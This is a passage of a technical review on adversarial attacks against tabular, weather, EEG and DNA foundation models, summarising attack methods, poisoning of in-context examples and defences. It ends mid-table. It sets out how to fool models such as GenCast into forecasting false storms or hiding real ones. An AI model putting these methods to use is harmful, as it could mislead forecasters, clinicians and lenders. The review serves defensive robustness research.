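The claim is weaker for TabPFN-TS, because its inputs don't seem to be binned. *Investigating Local Robustness of TabPFN on Small Numerical Binary Classification Tasks* (Scholten, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Leiden, describes how TabPFN version 2 maps every column, including the labels, to vectors without binning. In TabPFN-TS the past values are the labels, so a small change to one of them should affect the network smoothly. The output does use bins, but the model gives each bin a probability that varies smoothly. Preprocessing outside the network could still block the gradient, and an attacker would then need a differentiable substitute for that step.

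Scholten also ran gradient attacks directly on TabPFN version 2 as a classifier. On synthetic tables with large budgets, PGD succeeded against it about as often as against two simple classifiers, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine. These attacks changed the features of the row being classified, whereas an attack on TabPFN-TS would change the labels of earlier rows. Still, they show that usable gradients pass through the network.

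Those gradients don't always lead to the most damaging changes. On a breast cancer dataset with 142 test rows, Scholten let every value move by half a standard deviation, and PGD changed 24 of TabPFN's correct answers. Scholten then computed changes that fooled a logistic regression on 94 rows and gave the altered rows to TabPFN, which misclassified about 91 of them. This second attack was nearly four times as successful, although it never used TabPFN's gradients. A rougher test with one-step attacks on four other datasets gave an equally clear result for spam emails but mixed or uncertain results for the rest.

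One possible cause is overconfidence. If a classifier gives the correct class a probability of $p$, the gradient of the usual loss with respect to that class's raw score is $p - 1$. When $p$ rounds to 1 in the computer's arithmetic, this gradient is zero and PGD stops. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found such zero gradients in networks that read voting ballots, and overcame them with a different loss, based on the raw scores. Scholten found that extra random starting points helped PGD more than extra steps did, as one would expect if the loss is flat at many starting points. Repeating the breast cancer test with a loss on the raw scores would show whether overconfidence is the cause. TabPFN-TS is less likely to have the problem, because a forecast normally spreads its probability over many bins.

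## Attacks on tabular foundation models and two ways to defend them

Gradient attacks alone can miss the most damaging changes to a table row, as Scholten found with TabPFN, so a good test of a tabular foundation model also needs a search attack. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of attack on TabPFN version 2 and the first TabICL in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*. They also tried two defences, one that changes the model's weights and one that changes the labelled rows it takes as input.

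The credit dataset has 28 columns about loans from the platform Lending Club, and the model predicts which loans will go unpaid. The phishing dataset describes web addresses in 63 columns, and the intensive-care dataset describes patients in 186. The models read at most 10,000 labelled rows as context.

The attacker knows the model's weights and context but can alter only the row that the model is classifying. Djilani and colleagues attack only rows from the positive class (unpaid loans, phishing addresses and patients who died) and report robust accuracy as the share of these rows that the model still labels correctly. A model could therefore score 100% by assigning every row to that class.

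### Attacks that respect the rules between columns

An altered row has to describe something possible, or a system that checks its data would reject it. For example, a host name can't be longer than the web address that contains it. The credit data has 9 such rules, the phishing data 14 and the intensive-care data 31.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, adapted PGD to such data. Their gradient attack, CAPGD, turns each rule $\omega_i$ into a penalty that is zero when the row satisfies the rule and grows as the row moves further from satisfying it. The rule $a \le b$ could become $\max(0, a-b)$, for instance. The attack then tries to maximise

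$$\mathcal{L}'(x) = \ell\big(h(x), y\big) - \sum_i \text{penalty}(x, \omega_i),$$

where $h$ is the classifier, $y$ is the correct label and $\ell$ is the classification loss.

In each round, the attack takes a PGD step with momentum, then repairs the row by recalculating any column that a rule fixes as a function of others. The step size starts at twice the budget, and the attack halves it whenever progress stalls. The attack runs once from the original row and once from a random point nearby, in case the original is surrounded by rows that break the rules.

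The budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to 0.5, presumably after rescaling the columns, since changing a loan amount by half a dollar would be negligible. The attacker could change one column by 0.5, or all 28 columns of the credit data by about 0.09 each.

With these refinements, CAPGD lowered the accuracy of one small neural network on the phishing data from 93.6% to 10.9%. An earlier gradient attack with the same kind of penalties lowered it only to 91.9%. But CAPGD did not lower accuracy on a dataset of botnet traffic with 360 rules, where a genetic algorithm called MOEVA lowered another network's accuracy from 96.1% to zero. MOEVA evolves a population of altered rows, selecting those that make the correct label less probable, differ less from the original row and break fewer rules. It needs no gradients, but it is slow.

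The combined attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first and uses MOEVA only on rows where CAPGD fails. An altered row that breaks a rule counts as a failed attack.

### How the models compare

The table shows the percentage of positive rows that each model labelled correctly before and after CAA. XGBoost and random forests combine many decision trees. The five models below them are neural networks designed for tabular data. Every model in the table except TabPFN and TabICL was trained for one dataset.

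| Model | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN version 2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| STG | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |
| VIME | 67.1 → 2.8 | 92.5 → 47.1 | 72.3 → 50.3 |
| TabTransformer | 70.2 → 5.6 | 93.6 → 8.3 | 75.5 → 46.0 |
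| RLN | 68.1 → 0.0 | 94.4 → 10.6 | 77.5 → 60.9 |
| TabNet | 67.5 → 0.3 | 93.4 → 9.1 | 79.7 → 5.5 |

Out of every 100 unpaid loans, TabPFN flagged about 60 before the attack and 9 after it. Djilani and colleagues conclude that tabular foundation models are significantly more vulnerable than specialised ones. The two foundation models are significantly more vulnerable than the best specialised model, STG, but they rank between fourth and seventh out of nine for robustness on every dataset. Pretraining doesn't seem to have made them unusually fragile or unusually robust.

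STG learns to switch off unnecessary columns. That may be why it does so well, since an attacker gains nothing by changing those columns.

The foundation models are probably less robust than these figures suggest, at least on the phishing data. The table is based on 100 rounds of MOEVA's search, and raising the number of rounds from 50 to 200 more than halved both models' robust accuracy on that data. Simonetto and colleagues found the same effect on the botnet data, where two networks that looked at least fairly robust at 100 rounds fell to zero robust accuracy at 1,000.

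The gradient attack, CAPGD, was also much weaker against TabICL than against other models. On the phishing data, CAPGD alone left TabICL with 82.9% accuracy, and the search then reduced it to 20.2%. For RLN, the two figures were 11.5% and 10.6%. Gradient masking produces this pattern, and anyone who tested TabICL with CAPGD alone would have concluded that it was robust.

Djilani and colleagues may have made the foundation models easier to attack by running a single copy of each. The default is to average four copies that process the table differently. They report that using one copy made no significant difference to clean accuracy, but they don't report its effect on robustness.

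### Attack transfer and secret contexts

Djilani and colleagues measured attack transfer by taking the rows that CAA had altered to fool one model and giving them to the others. On the credit data, rows altered to fool VIME cut accuracy to 9.9% for TabPFN and 8.8% for TabICL, about as low as direct attacks did. On the phishing data, rows altered to fool RLN cut TabICL's accuracy to 17.5%, below the 20.3% from the direct attack. CAA could have made the same changes when attacking TabICL directly, so it must have missed some that would have fooled the model.

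Transfer in the other direction was weaker but still substantial. Rows altered to fool TabPFN reduced XGBoost from 67.9% to 32.7% on the credit data and from 97.4% to 53.1% on the phishing data, but reduced STG only from 66.0% to 65.0% on the credit data. Attacks did not transfer especially well between the two foundation models. On the credit data, rows altered to fool TabICL left TabPFN at 26.0%, while those altered to fool TabTransformer left it at 11.7%. One would expect the opposite if pretraining on artificial tables gave both foundation models the same weaknesses.

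An attacker might have a copy of TabPFN but not know which labelled rows a bank gives the model as context. Djilani and colleagues simulated this by attacking a copy with a different context, then testing the altered rows on the real model. The table shows the real model's robust accuracy under this attack.

| Context of the attacker's copy | TabPFN, credit | TabICL, credit | TabPFN, intensive care | TabICL, intensive care |
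|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rows as the target | 9.2 | 10.1 | 30.8 | 30.5 |
| 10,000 rows drawn from the same dataset | 32.6 | 27.9 | 35.4 | 40.3 |
| A tenth of the target's rows | 46.0 | 43.4 | 36.9 | 50.4 |

Keeping the context secret helps on the credit data, though results there varied a lot between runs, and it helps TabPFN very little on the intensive-care data. The VIME result also suggests that secrecy is a poor defence. VIME had no access to TabPFN's context, and an attacker who trained a similar network on plenty of similar loans could do about as much damage as one who knew everything.

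### Two min-max problems

Adversarial fine-tuning applies the min-max problem of adversarial training to a pretrained model that also reads a context:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(h(x+\delta \mid X_{\text{c}}, Y_{\text{c}}, \theta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Here $X_{\text{c}}$ and $Y_{\text{c}}$ are the features and labels of the context rows, $\theta$ is the weights and $\Delta$ is the set of changes within the budget, which is 0.3 for both defences. The context has to supply both the examples and the rows to attack, so the procedure goes as follows:

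1. Split the labelled rows into several parts.
2. Treat one part as new rows and the others as the context.
3. Attack the new rows.
4. Update the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked rows, using their correct labels.
5. Repeat with each of the other parts, then split the rows differently and start again.

At the end, the model has new weights but reads the original, clean context.

Adversarial in-context learning keeps the weights fixed and looks for a change $\delta^*$ to the context rows:

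$$\min_{\delta^* \in \Delta^*}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(h(x+\delta \mid X_{\text{c}}+\delta^*, Y_{\text{c}}, \theta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The splitting and the attack are the same, with five parts, but instead of updating the weights, the procedure puts the attacked rows back into the context with their original labels. With 10,000 rows, it would attack 2,000 using the other 8,000 as context, replace those 2,000 with their attacked versions, and then attack the next 2,000 using the partly altered context. Each attack starts from the clean version of a row, so the total change to a row never exceeds the budget.

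Suppose an attack makes an unpaid loan look like a typical repaid one. The defender adds the altered loan to the context, still labelled as unpaid. When an attacker later disguises another unpaid loan in the same way, the context already contains a similar row with the correct label.

Solving the second formula means finding the context that minimises the loss under attack, but the procedure doesn't do this. It only maximises the loss on each row, treated as if it were new, without guaranteeing that the resulting context helps. Djilani and colleagues prove that the procedure converges, but they assume that each replacement lowers the expected loss under attack. That assumption is the main thing that needs to be shown, so the case for the method rests on the experiments.

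### What the defences achieved

The next table shows robust accuracy under CAA. Each defence appears twice, because Djilani and colleagues built it once with CAPGD and once with CAA.

| Defence | TabPFN: credit | phishing | intensive care | TabICL: credit | phishing | intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 25.2 | 30.8 | 10.2 | 20.2 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning with CAPGD | 12.8 | 31.8 | 25.7 | 4.3 | 16.8 | 14.8 |
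| Fine-tuning with CAA | 12.0 | 31.2 | 31.1 | 20.4 | 22.6 | 32.2 |
| Context built with CAPGD | 14.7 | 25.9 | 42.5 | 20.8 | 31.0 | 50.3 |
| Context built with CAA | 41.2 | 69.4 | 51.5 | 39.6 | 75.6 | 54.7 |

The context built with CAA clearly worked best. Fine-tuning with CAA had little effect except for TabICL on the credit data, and fine-tuning with CAPGD made TabICL worse on all three datasets. On a fourth dataset, about home-equity credit, TabPFN scored 0.3% with no defence, 0.1% after fine-tuning with CAA and 35.4% with the altered context.

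Accuracy on clean data fell only slightly. With the context built using CAA, TabPFN's accuracy on all test rows, positive and negative, fell from 68.1% to 67.5% on credit, from 96.4% to 95.3% on phishing and from 85.8% to 85.4% on intensive care. TabICL's largest fall was from 83.6% to 81.5%, on intensive care. These small falls also show that the defended models' scores didn't come from labelling far more rows as positive, which would have misclassified many more negative rows.

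The defence makes a tabular foundation model less convenient to use, since such a model normally needs no training. Building TabPFN's context with CAPGD, the less compute-intensive attack, took about two hours on the credit data and nearly six on the intensive-care data. Anyone who regularly adds new labelled rows would have to repeat at least some of this work.

### Whether the fine-tuning was too gentle

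Djilani and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning did badly because these models rely more on their context than on their weights for a new task. A simpler explanation is that the weights hardly changed. The learning rate was one in a million, and training ran for at most 20 epochs (passes through the data). The AdamW optimiser usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate in each update. If there were five parts and one update per part, as in the written procedure, there would be at most 100 updates, and no weight would change by much more than 0.0001. Smaller batches would allow larger changes, but the paper doesn't give the batch size.

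Other researchers use higher learning rates for ordinary fine-tuning. In one of its fine-tuning modes, the library *TabTune* (2025) defaults to ten in a million for TabPFN and two in a million for TabICL. *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tried three rates on TabPFN-3, ranging from one in a million to a hundred times that. *Do Existing Preconditioners Improve Biomedical Tabular Foundation Learning?* (2026) fine-tuned TabPFN 2.5 for up to 20 epochs at 500 times Djilani and colleagues' rate. None of these works trained on attacked rows, so they don't show which rate would make a model robust.

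However, fine-tuning with CAPGD lowered TabICL's clean score on the intensive-care data from 75.5% to 54.6%, so the weights moved enough to change many predictions. The model may only have become more or less likely to predict death, which takes much less change to the weights than learning to rely on different columns. Fine-tuning at several higher learning rates, until robust accuracy stopped rising or clean accuracy collapsed, would settle whether a less cautious version works. Until someone does this, the results show that one very cautious version of adversarial fine-tuning failed, but they are little evidence about the method in general.

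### The altered context under a different attack

When Djilani and colleagues built TabPFN's context with CAPGD, the model scored 94.7% against CAPGD on the phishing data, close to its clean score of 95.6%. Against CAA it scored 25.9%, barely above the undefended model's 25.2%. Fine-tuning with CAPGD did better against CAA, reaching 31.8%, although Djilani and colleagues write that the context defence did better in all cases.

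This casts doubt on the best results too, because the context with the highest scores was both built and tested with CAA. The test allowed larger changes (0.5 instead of 0.3) but used the same search with the same number of rounds. A fairer test would use an attack that played no part in building the context. Longer searches are an obvious choice, since they did so much damage to the undefended models on the phishing data. Another option is to give the defended TabPFN the rows altered to fool VIME. Djilani and colleagues already had those rows, so this test would have taken almost no extra work, but they report no transfer results for the defended models.

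### Adversarially trained specialised models

The same paper compares the altered contexts with five adversarially trained specialised networks. On the credit data, adversarial training raised TabTransformer's score under CAA from 5.6% to 69.9% and RLN's from 0.0% to 63.0%, well above TabPFN's 41.2% and TabICL's 39.6%. The other three networks did badly, with STG scoring 13.4%, VIME 10.2% and TabNet zero.

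Djilani and colleagues argue that the foundation models are more consistent across datasets. This is true compared with STG, VIME and TabNet, but on the three main datasets, the lowest scores of RLN (52.3%) and TabTransformer (52.9%) are higher than those of the foundation models. The home-equity data supports the argument better, since RLN fell to 24.5% and TabTransformer to 2.4%, while the altered contexts kept TabPFN at 35.4% and TabICL at 40.8%.

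The specialised models also had a harder test, because Simonetto and colleagues trained them on examples from PGD, a weaker attack than CAA. In many cases they were still robust to CAA. A context built with a gradient attack gave much less protection. It raised TabPFN from 9.0% to 14.7% on the credit data, while training on PGD examples raised RLN by 63 points on the same data. So adversarial training works on tables, at least for some small networks, and changing the context is not yet a good substitute for changing the weights.

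Some of the extreme scores come from the way the paper measures robustness. Adversarially trained TabNet scored 91.8% under CAA on the phishing data, the highest of any model. But *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) reports that this kind of model is only 70.0% accurate overall on clean phishing data, and its figures imply that the model flags about 59% of legitimate addresses as phishing. STG scored low on the credit data mostly because it flagged only 16.7% of unpaid loans before any attack. The attack removed just 3.3 points.

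The results in the paper by Djilani and colleagues give 13.4% for adversarially trained STG on the credit data, but the introduction gives 81.5%, which would make it the most robust model by far. The 13.4% is almost certainly right for this model, because Simonetto and colleagues measured 12.1% in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*. The 81.5% may belong to a version of STG trained with extra artificial data. In *TabularBench*, that version flags 83.3% of unpaid loans before an attack but classifies only 50.5% of all loans correctly. So even if the 81.5% is genuine, it probably describes a model that flags most loans.

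### Other tests of attacks and defences

No one appears to have repeated these experiments with the same attacks, or to have run CAA on TabPFN-3.5 or TabICLv2. In the closest work to a replication, *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) attacked TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost on two datasets of network traffic. They trained a small neural network to imitate each model's predicted probabilities, ran PGD on the imitation and gave the altered rows to the real model. The attacker could change every column without following any rules between columns, so some of the rows may describe impossible traffic.

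The study's main addition is a comparison with random noise of the same maximum size, which Djilani and colleagues lack. On one dataset, with changes of up to 0.2 standard deviations, the attack flipped 38 percentage points more of TabPFN's correct predictions than noise did. On the other, with changes of up to 0.3, the difference was 54 points. XGBoost was about as vulnerable, with maximum differences of 39 and 52 points. Strangely, the difference for TabICL on the first dataset was 35 points at 0.05 standard deviations but less than one point at 0.5, because by then noise alone flipped almost as many predictions. The study supports the finding that both these models and conventional ones are vulnerable, but it did not test either defence.

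*When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data*, presented at ICML 2026, gives separate support for preparing a model by changing its context. It deals with people who change their own data to get a better decision, such as loan applicants who learn what the bank looks for. It adds examples to the context that imitate such changes, leaves the weights unchanged, and reports better predictions on manipulated data. However, adjusting an application to suit the bank's criteria is a much weaker attack than CAA.

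A defence that relies on the context also depends on attackers being unable to tamper with that context. Djilani and colleagues assume that the attacker can read the labelled rows but not change them. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, dropped this assumption and tested TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3.5 on 30 datasets. The attacker overwrote a random context row with an exact copy of the row to be classified, but with the wrong label. One such copy among at most 2,400 rows flipped 53% of TabICLv2's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN-3.5's, and three copies flipped almost all of them. Copies with the correct label flipped almost none, so the wrong label caused the flips. Predictions for other rows hardly changed, so the attack would be hard to notice from overall accuracy.

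Conventional tabular models can also be fooled by the same poisoned rows. A random forest trained on them gave the wrong answer almost every time, and CatBoost, another tree-based method, did so about as often as the foundation models. But a conventional model has to be retrained before a false row has any effect, whereas a foundation model uses the row at its next prediction, and the attacker can delete it afterwards.

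Less targeted tampering does less harm. Nassiri and colleagues relabelled malicious traffic in the context as harmless. At the largest setting, 20%, TabPFN-2.5 was still 98.9% accurate on one dataset, though TabICL fell to 88.2%. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested an attack that targets the most influential context rows. The attack reduced TabPFN's average score over 49 datasets from 0.854 to 0.828, and XGBoost's from 0.828 to 0.782.

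Alparslan recommends checking the context before each prediction, and a search for duplicates of the new row would catch the exact copies. A broader check that removed any row whose label disagreed with the labels of similar rows might conflict with adversarial in-context learning, which fills the context with unpaid loans that look like repaid ones. The check could remove the rows that provide the protection.

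## Evidence from weather, brain-signal and DNA models

The forecasters that Zhang and colleagues attacked usually take 128 numbers as input at a time. A global weather model takes millions, a brain-signal model takes thousands, and a DNA model takes letters instead of numbers. Attacks on these three kinds of model help show whether the weakness depends on the size and type of the input.

### Weather: false and hidden storms in GenCast

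GenCast, from Google DeepMind, forecasts global weather from two snapshots of the atmosphere, 12 hours apart. At the resolution that researchers attacked, each snapshot has more than 5 million values (temperature, wind, pressure and so on at 65,160 grid points). GenCast does only one task, so it isn't quite a foundation model in the sense that TabPFN is, but it is a large pretrained model that anyone can download. GraphCast, FourCastNet and Aurora are too (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025, *FABLE*).

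No instrument measures the weather at exactly those grid points, so weather centres estimate it by combining readings from satellites, balloons, ships and land stations with their previous forecast, a process called data assimilation. About 90% of the data comes from nearly a hundred satellites run by several countries. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) considers an attacker who has hacked one of these satellites or is the country that operates it. A satellite in polar orbit passes over every part of the Earth about twice a day, so an attacker who controls one could influence every grid point a little.

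GenCast's forecasting method makes it hard to attack with gradients. It refines random noise in 40 steps into a snapshot of the atmosphere 12 hours ahead, then uses that snapshot as input for the next 12 hours, so a two-day forecast takes 160 steps. Calculating an exact gradient means tracing the input's effect back through every step, which takes too much computation. The starting noise also differs from run to run, so a perturbation that works once may fail the next time.

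Earlier attacks on image generators of this type replaced the whole denoising process with a single step from a randomly chosen noise level. Imgrund and colleagues use two steps for each 12 hours, one from the noisier half of the process and one from the cleaner half, and draw new noise levels in each of 50 rounds. With a single step instead, their attack induced only 34% as much extra rain, 59% as much wind and 72% as much warming. Two older attacks that use a single step couldn't produce extreme wind or rain within the budget.

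The main test was whether the attack could create false extremes in two-day forecasts for 100 of the world's most populous urban centres. At the largest budget, the attack raised the forecast wind speed by an average of 30.7 metres per second (111 km/h), the temperature by 24.6 °C and 12-hour rainfall by 221 mm. Much smaller budgets were enough to push forecasts past the threshold for an extreme event, roughly the top 1% of values for the location.

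Imgrund and colleagues also altered forecasts to hide three real disasters, starting two and a half days before each one peaked. In the altered forecast for Cyclone Amphan, which struck South Asia in 2020, the storm dropped its rain over the ocean and weakened before it reached land. In the one for Hurricane Katrina, the storm missed New Orleans. The attack on the forecast for the 2006 European heat wave made it too cold, with temperatures of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which a meteorologist would question immediately.

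### How small the changes to GenCast's input were

According to the abstract, the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements. That figure is the increase in noise relative to the background error, which is the typical gap between the previous short-range forecast and the assimilated state. It is not the share of values altered, because the attack can change every variable at every grid point. With the increase limited to 0.25%, an average of about 0.08% was enough for extreme wind or heat, and less than 0.05% for extreme rain.

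The perturbation itself was probably larger than these percentages suggest. Independent errors add as squares, so if the background error has standard deviation $\sigma_b$ and the perturbation has standard deviation $\epsilon$, the total is

$$\sqrt{\sigma_b^2 + \epsilon^2}.$$

The total rises by 0.08% if $\epsilon$ is about 4% of $\sigma_b$, and by 0.25% if it is about 7%. The paper's wording could also mean that $\epsilon$ itself is 0.08% or 0.25% of $\sigma_b$, but that reading doesn't fit the detection results.

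Those results come from a test that checks whether the total variance is too high. It gives the defender an unrealistic advantage by assuming the background error is known exactly. The test flagged about 3% of the attacks on wind and temperature and 0.2% of those on rain. It also flagged 46% of the temperature attacks made with one of the older methods, which needed a budget below 0.25% on average. If $\epsilon$ were 0.25% of $\sigma_b$, the variance would rise by only 0.0006%. The test could not have detected such a small rise, because a variance estimated from 10 million values varies by about 0.045% by chance alone.

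A perturbation of 4% of the ordinary error is still tiny, typically 0.04 °C if the background error for temperature is 1 °C. The variance test is also narrow because it ignores where the changes are, and a perturbation computed to build a storm over one city may well have a spatial pattern. Deng and colleagues, who attacked a smaller weather model, measure how much an attack disturbs the correlation between neighbouring places. A similar check might catch more perturbations.

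The attack would be harder in practice than in the experiment. Imgrund and colleagues altered the assimilated grid directly, whereas a satellite operator can alter only the readings that go into it. The operator would have to choose the false readings before the assimilated grid exists, and keep the attack going as new forecasts replaced the old ones.

It is also unclear how much of the response is a flaw in GenCast. Weather is chaotic, so a good model should amplify some small changes. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026), which also works with GenCast, distinguishes input changes that reflect plausible states of the atmosphere from adversarial ones that exploit artefacts of the model. Running Imgrund and colleagues' altered inputs through a traditional physics-based model would show which kind they are, but they discuss such a model only as a defence,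 to double-check forecasts of extreme weather. They note that this check would miss storms hidden by an attack, since a forecast of mild weather wouldn't trigger it. They did not try adversarial training, which they expect to require too much computation.

Indirect evidence suggests that such changes are partly specific to one model. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) does the reverse of an attack, using gradients to find changes to the starting conditions that improve forecasts. Vonich and Hakim's earlier work cut GraphCast's ten-day error by an average of 86%, but the same starting conditions cut the error of another model, Pangu-Weather, by at most 21%. In the new experiment, they kept a change to the starting conditions only if it helped both models, and put the remaining corrections into GraphCast's weights.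 This narrowed the gap between the two models' improvements from 64% to 10%. An attacker with two public models could probably find perturbations that transfer to a third by keeping only those that harm both.

### FourCastNet and larger changes

FourCastNet, from Nvidia, reads 20 variables on a finer grid, or about 20.8 million values. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to make its 24-hour forecast resemble the weather five days ahead. Their attack follows the gradient towards this target, with penalties for forecasts that become jagged or leave the normal range. One version changed only near-ground temperatures across the globe, and moved the temperature forecast towards the target. Another changed those temperatures only within a rectangle over South America. The forecast there changed but didn't match the target well, possibly because FourCastNet mixes in information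 from neighbouring areas.

Arif and colleagues stress that their perturbations are smaller than random noise that FourCastNet tolerates. The noise has a size of 0.3 standard deviations on every input value, and the Euclidean length of the perturbation is 0.565 times that of the noise for the global attack and 0.105 times for the regional one. But the noise covers all 20.8 million values, while the global attack alters one in 20 of them and the regional attack one in 346. Per altered value, the typical change is therefore larger than the noise:

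$$0.565 \times \sqrt{20} \approx 2.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.105 \times \sqrt{346} \approx 2.0$$

times as large, or about 0.76 and 0.59 standard deviations. If these are standard deviations of temperature over the whole globe (roughly 20 °C), the typical change is more than 10 °C. A meteorologist would notice that, and tomorrow's forecast ought to change a lot if today's temperatures are wrong by 10 °C. The study is much weaker evidence of fragility than the attack on GenCast.

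The comparison with noise does show that the pattern of a change matters. *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025) added up to 50% random noise to the starting conditions, and the model still produced a coherent forecast. This is probably because weather models of this kind quickly damp small-scale noise, as Vonich and Hakim mention. Independent noise at each grid point is mostly small-scale, whereas Arif and colleagues' perturbation is smooth and so survives. Smooth random changes of the same size to the same variable would be a fairer baseline. The study did not include a defence.

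### Brain signals: attacks through a shared encoder

Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Models use these recordings, for example, to detect seizures or to let a paralysed person control a device by imagining movements. EEG foundation models are usually encoders, networks that turn a recording into a vector. A hospital or company downloads a public encoder, adds a final layer for its own task and keeps the resulting model private.

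In *SW-ProxyCE*, Cong, Liu and Wu (2026) ask whether keeping the model private protects it. Their attacker can't query the private model and has only the public encoder and 20 labelled recordings per class. The attacker must also be able to alter a recording after the headset captures it and before it reaches the model.

The attack begins by running the labelled recordings through the encoder and averaging the vectors for each class $c$ to get a typical vector, $p_c$. (It first rescales the vectors so that directions in which recordings of the same class vary a lot don't dominate.) For a recording $x$ of class $y$, with rescaled vector $z(x)$, the loss is

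$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(z(x),\,p_y)}}{\sum_c e^{\cos(z(x),\,p_c)}}.$$

The loss is low when the recording resembles its own class more than other classes. One step of the fast gradient sign method raises the loss by moving every value of the recording by 0.1 standard deviations.

Cong and colleagues tested three general-purpose encoders on recognising imagined movements, emotions and seizures from brain signals. The table shows averages across these tests. Balanced accuracy gives each class equal weight, and the last column is the share of correct predictions that became wrong under attack.

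| How the owner trained the private model | Balanced accuracy before | Balanced accuracy after | Predictions overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer only | 57.3% | 25.5% | 59.9% |
| All weights | 63.5% | 49.5% | 27.5% |

Across both kinds of model, the attack overturned 43.7% of correct predictions, compared with 7.6% for random noise. Attacks transfer much better here than between independently pretrained forecasters, presumably because the private model inherits the encoder's weights and therefore many of its weaknesses.

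The attack assumes that the attacker knows which movement the user is imagining, because its loss uses the recording's correct label. The undefended models identify the movement correctly only about half the time on the four-way task. An attacker who had to guess would often push the recording away from the wrong class and would probably do less damage.

The labelled recordings matter less. In the main tests, they come from the same dataset as the private model's training data, and sometimes from the same person. When Cong and colleagues instead used recordings from one person in a different dataset, made with different equipment, the attack still lowered balanced accuracy on the movement task by an average of 16.7 points.

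Cong and colleagues did not test any dedicated defence. Retraining all the weights weakens the attack, but not reliably, since the share of overturned predictions for fully retrained models ranges from 5% to 91%. It also protects only against attackers working from the public copy, because it moves the private model away from that copy without making it harder to attack for someone who has the private model's weights.

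Defences exist for smaller EEG models. *SAFE* (2026) describes one by Chen and colleagues that aligns the EEG data and then applies adversarial training. This defence improved accuracy on both clean and attacked recordings, whereas adversarial training usually lowers image models' accuracy on clean data. It is not yet known whether the defence would work on a pretrained encoder.

### Noise and lost electrodes

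Developers of EEG models worry more about loose electrodes than about attackers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Širca, Alimardani and colleagues, 2026) compared six EEG foundation models with EEGNet, a small network trained separately for each task. The robustness tests excluded one of the six, BIOT, because it learned almost none of the tasks.

When the noise had about three times the power of the signal, a model called BrainOmni lost 6.3 points of balanced accuracy, while the other models lost 11.9 to 20.1. But when each electrode had a 50% chance of going silent, BrainOmni lost the most of any model, 12.8 points. Much of that drop came from filling the silent electrodes with zeros. When Širca and colleagues removed them from the input instead, BrainOmni lost only 2.4 points. So resistance to noise doesn't even predict resistance to missing electrodes.

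A rough comparison shows that attacks need far less power than noise to do similar damage. In Cong and colleagues' tests, moving every value by 0.1 standard deviations, which adds a hundredth of the signal's power, lowered the fully retrained models' scores by 14 points on average. Širca and colleagues needed about 300 times as much power to do similar damage with noise. The comparison is rough because the datasets and most of the models differ. Širca and colleagues leave open whether adversarial training would help against the faults they tested.

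### DNA: no change is arbitrarily small

A DNA sequence is a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and the smallest possible change replaces, adds or removes one letter. In a sequence of 70 letters, that is 1.4% of the input. The change may also matter biologically, since a single different letter can cause disease. If an attack turns a working piece of DNA into a broken one and the model's answer changes, the new answer may be correct.

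Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *GenoArmory*, tested five pretrained models: DNABERT-2, two versions of Nucleotide Transformer, GenomeOcean and HyenaDNA. They fine-tuned each on 26 classification tasks, such as recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. The attacker alters a sequence before the model classifies it, as someone with access to a laboratory's files could. (*GenoArmory* doesn't cover false sequences in the training data, which *Poisoning the Genome* (2026) investigates.)

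Two of the four attacks, BertAttack and TextFooler, come from language processing. They look for the parts of the input that matter most to the prediction and replace them until the prediction changes. On average, BertAttack removed 99.0% of the models' accuracy and TextFooler removed 94.7%. PGD removed 39.1%, and FIMBA, the only attack designed for genetic data, removed 37.1%.

The first two figures are less alarming than they look. On text, these attacks replace words with others that keep the meaning, but DNA has no synonyms, so the altered sequence may no longer belong to its original class. Luo and colleagues also don't compare the attacks with random replacements or report, alongside these results, how many letters the attacks changed. That number matters because an attack that can change much of a sequence will almost always succeed.

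The PGD average is misleading for a different reason. For HyenaDNA it is 47.9%, but PGD removed more than 90% of the accuracy on 12 tasks and about 25% or less on the other 14. This sharp split could mean that PGD failed on some tasks for technical reasons.

*SafeGenes* (2025) offers some support from related models. It attacked both the input sequences and the internal vectors of genomic models, and reported large drops in performance even for ESM1b and ESM1v, two large protein models.

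### Defences borrowed from language models

Luo and colleagues also tested defences, all of which involve further training. The simplest adds sequences altered by TextFooler to the training data. FreeLB, a form of adversarial training for language models, perturbs the internal vectors with several gradient steps. ADFAR combines adversarial training, detection of suspicious inputs and some random replacement. The last trains on GenoAdv, a collection of sequences altered by BertAttack, TextFooler and FIMBA. The table shows the percentage of accuracy that remained under attack, averaged over the five models.

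| Defence | BertAttack | TextFooler | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 5.3 | 60.9 |
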